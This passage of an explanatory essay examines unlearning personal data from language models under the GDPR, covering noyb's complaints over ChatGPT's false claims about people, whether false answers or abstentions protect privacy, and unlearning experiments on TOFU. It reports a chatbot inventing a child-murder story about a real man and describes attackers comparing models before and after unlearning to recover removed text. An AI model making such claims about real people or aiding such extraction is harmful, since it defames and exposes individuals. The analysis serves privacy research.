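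The EDPB also writes in its opinion that people may be able to extract "accurate or inaccurate" personal data from a model, and that the inaccurate data arises from the model's statistical inference. This implies that a false statement can be personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026) argue that whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. If an unlearned model outputs "Maren Oskeld was born in Aarhus", it presents the claim as fact. The case for calling the statement personal data would be weaker if the user had asked for a short story about her.

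Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reports on its talks with companies about AI products from 2021 to 2025. The report's observations on AI have chapters on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy or erasure. The talks are voluntary and separate from formal inquiries, so the report is no substitute for a ruling on a complaint.

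### noyb's complaints against OpenAI

The privacy group noyb filed complaints against OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 over false statements that ChatGPT had made about people. Both complaints concern ordinary confabulation, not unlearning, but a false statement about a named person raises the same questions under the accuracy duty whichever process led to it.

In April 2024, noyb filed the first complaint with the Austrian authority, over a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. According to the complaint, he asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date, and the company told him this was impossible. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case. An Irish complaints unit took over in January 2025, and the case was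 still pending in December 2025.

The second complaint is about a much more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) recounts that the chatbot said he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave the number and gender of his children and his home town. The Decoder reported that nobody knew where ChatGPT had obtained these details. OpenAI said it was reviewing the case and researching ways to reduce hallucinations.

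Holmen told the BBC that the answer was damaging to him and that he feared somebody might read it and believe it (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). noyb describes only an answer that Holmen himself received, so the complaint is largely about the risk of harm to his reputation. The correct details in the answer increase that risk, because a reader who knows his family could take them as confirmation of the rest.

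noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output, to fine-tune the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results, and to pay a fine. Ireland has led the case since June 2025, and noyb's case page still listed it as pending in late November 2026.

Both complaints ended up in Ireland because, under Article 56 of the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases. Under Article 60, the Irish authority must send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. The GDPR lets authorities order correction or erasure, restrict or ban data processing, and impose fines.

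noyb's arguments bear on unlearning even though neither case involves it. When Schrems complained about his birthday, OpenAI said it could block the data on certain prompts but could not correct them. noyb objects that a company can't just hide false information while continuing to process it internally, because the GDPR covers internal data too. If the authorities agree, suppression might not be enough for an erasure request either. No authority has ruled on this point in the two cases.

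noyb also says that Holmen cannot be sure the false story is fully erased unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks about a person, and it has stopped calling him a murderer, but noyb suspects that the incorrect data may remain. Retraining would offer less certainty than this suggests. Jansen and Meyerdierks point out that hallucinations don't reproduce errors in the training data, so there may be no stored murder story to remove. Kalai and colleagues' explanation of guessing implies that a retrained model with less information about Holmen could still invent something about him.

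### Whether an unrelated falsehood protects a secret

A false answer can protect privacy in one sense. If a model names a town unconnected to Oskeld's true birthplace, a reader learns nothing about where she was born. Liu and colleagues' scoring reflected this view, since a fluent false answer could get full marks for privacy.

"Unrelated" is a stricter condition than "false". A model that named every town except the right one would reveal the answer by omission, which is the problem with over-suppression. An unrelated answer has to be right as often as a blind guess would be. Let $Y$ be the true town and $A$ the town the model names, chosen independently of $Y$. Then the probability that the model is right is

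$$P(A=Y)=\sum_c P(A=c)\,P(Y=c)\;\le\;\max_c P(Y=c),$$

where the sum runs over all possible towns $c$. If a reader who knew nothing about Oskeld would consider 50 towns equally likely, an unrelated answer has a 2% chance of being right. It protects the secret only by being wrong 98% of the time.

This conflicts directly with the accuracy duty, because a specific answer that doesn't disclose her birthplace is almost certain to be inaccurate. Admitting ignorance avoids the conflict because it makes no claim about where she was born.

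A false answer that reveals nothing true can still do harm. A wrong birthplace may be a nuisance, while an invented crime could lead to someone losing a job. A developer who chooses the false answers, as MEOW's designers did for TOFU's fictitious authors, could keep them harmless. But with real people, the developer would be deliberately training a model to make inaccurate statements about them, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to take every reasonable step against inaccuracy.

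A made-up answer can still imply the true one, as some answers from Yuan and colleagues' NPO model did. Such an answer can harm the person it describes by both revealing private information and adding something false to it.

### What a refusal or noise can reveal

Noise contains no false claims about Oskeld, but it spoils the chatbot's answers for anyone whose question involves her, and perhaps for people who share her name. It can also draw attention to her, because a user who gets normal text about other novelists and broken text about her may suspect that the company has removed something.

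Abstention carries the same risk when it is tied to a name. "I can't discuss this person" suggests that a rule exists, and perhaps that she asked for one. "I don't have any information about her" is less revealing, but how much less depends on what the model says about strangers. Let $a$ be the probability that the model abstains about someone whose data the company removed, and $b$ the probability that it abstains about someone it never learned about. By Bayes' rule, a user who sees an abstention, and who has to decide between these two explanations, should update as follows:

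$$\text{odds of a removal afterwards} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{a}{b}.$$

Suppose one in a thousand such people has had data removed, and the model abstains on 95% of questions about those people. If it abstains on only 0.1% of questions about strangers and invents answers to the rest, one abstention raises the probability of a removal from 0.1% to about 49%. If it abstains on half of the questions about strangers, the probability rises only to about 0.2%.

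A person's privacy therefore depends partly on how the model answers questions about other people. TOFU's reference models usually invented answers about authors they had not been trained on, so an "I don't know" from such a model would stand out, but it would look ordinary from a chatbot that routinely gives that answer about obscure people. Shen and colleagues' method, LUNAR, has an advantage here because it imitates the way a model already responds when it lacks information about imaginary subjects.

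A model that refused everything would reveal nothing about who had made a request, but it would be useless. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report something close to this in *Confess What You Know*, where they trained a Llama 2 model to reply "I don't know" to questions about a tenth of TOFU's authors. Afterwards, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones was about 0.02 for the forgotten authors, the retained authors, well-known real authors and general facts alike. The model still gave the true answers about the forgotten authors an average probability of 0.67, so the training had not removed those details.

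### Traces of a removed text

Someone with access to more than the model's replies may not need a refusal to tell what the model was meant to forget. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (ICML 2025) found that an auditor could still detect, with very high confidence, texts that language models had supposedly unlearned.

Detecting that a model was trained on a text can disclose private information, even without making the model recite the text. If a clinic had fine-tuned a model on its patients' records, evidence that one person's record was among them would show that the person had been a patient. The EDPB's opinion mentions this sort of inference as one reason authorities should examine claims of anonymity thoroughly.

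The same paper found that unlearning can make privacy worse. An attacker who compares a model before and after unlearning may learn more about the removed text than the original model alone would have revealed, and may even reconstruct parts of it. The risk comes both from attackers who can inspect the model's internals and from those who can't. If the model is downloadable, the company can't prevent this comparison, because copies of the earlier version remain in circulation.

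These results concern what remains in the model, so making it abstain instead of confabulate would not remove the risk. An honest-sounding "I don't know" may be the best answer for Oskeld's reputation even if the erasure is incomplete.

### Requests that do not match what the model learned

A person who asks for erasure can't see what the model has memorized. Oskeld might list her birthplace and her parents' names, when the model has memorized her birthplace and her old address but not her parents' names. Kim and colleagues call this mismatch "forget-set misalignment" and tested both kinds of mistake on TOFU.

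The researchers chose 20 fictitious authors and sorted 15 questions about each into three groups of five. They taught a model the answers to two groups and withheld the third. In one test, gradient ascent targeted only one of the taught groups. In the other, it targeted that group and the withheld one. The table shows the average probability of the correct answers before unlearning and after 60 steps.

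| Answers | Before | Request omits some taught answers | Same request plus never-taught answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught and in the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Taught but left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors, to be kept | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

In the first test, the answers left out of the request became only slightly less likely than those about unrelated authors, so their decline came from general damage to the model rather than from forgetting that spread from one fact about a person to the rest. A company that makes its model unlearn only what Oskeld lists should expect the model to keep whatever she leaves out.

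Adding never-taught answers hardly affected the requested ones but did much more damage to the answers the model was supposed to keep. To explain this, Kim and colleagues approximate the effect of one training step on the loss for retained answers. With equal numbers of taught and never-taught answers in the request, it is

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\eta}{2}\left(g_{\text{taught}}\cdot g_{\text{keep}} + g_{\text{never}}\cdot g_{\text{keep}}\right).$$

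Here $\eta$ is the step size, and each $g$ is a gradient, the direction in the model's weights that most increases the loss on that group of answers. A large product means the unlearning step also harms the retained answers. The product was much larger for never-taught answers than for taught ones. According to the researchers, the updates for never-taught answers have no specific memory to target, so they disturb knowledge that many answers share.

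The way gradient ascent scales its updates probably contributes. The updates start out tiny for tokens to which the model assigns high probability and near their maximum size for tokens it assigns low probability, so most of the early change would come from facts the model hasn't learned. The researchers used gradient ascent without a retain loss in this test, and a retain loss should reduce the damage. The harm to knowledge outside the benchmark was also less clear. The overlap with correct answers about real authors was 0.776 after the first request and 0.750 after the second.

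An overly broad request could also create a privacy risk, though Kim and colleagues did not test for one. If the model never learned Oskeld's parents' names, its weights contain no information about those names. Training it to make the names unlikely would make the weights depend on them, and by Deeb and Roger's definition the model would then hold information it lacked before.

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to build the forget set from the model's own answers about a person. Their system prompts the model for facts, splits the replies into single claims and keeps those that the model repeats consistently. On TOFU, 54% of the facts it collected were not among those the model had been taught, compared with 68% and 91% for two other methods that don't use the training data. The loss on retained answers rose least with their system, by 0.11, and most with the 91% method, by 3.53. Three forget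 sets that also differ in other ways are too few to establish a general relationship between the share of untaught facts and the loss.

Some of the 54% may be stable confabulations, which are false claims that the model repeats consistently. Kim and colleagues deliberately keep these in the forget set because users would still see them. Including them fits the accuracy duty better than limiting the set to true facts, since a person also has reason to want a persistent falsehood removed.

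However, the system discards claims that vary from one reply to the next, because unlearning needs a particular statement to target. If a model gives a different false birthday each time, the system removes none of them. The system also works with short facts, such as a birthplace or an employer, and the researchers say long narratives would need a different approach. The story about Holmen was such a narrative. To prevent shifting or elaborate falsehoods, a company would have to change the model's tendency to answer when it lacks information, and removing a list of facts does not change that tendency.
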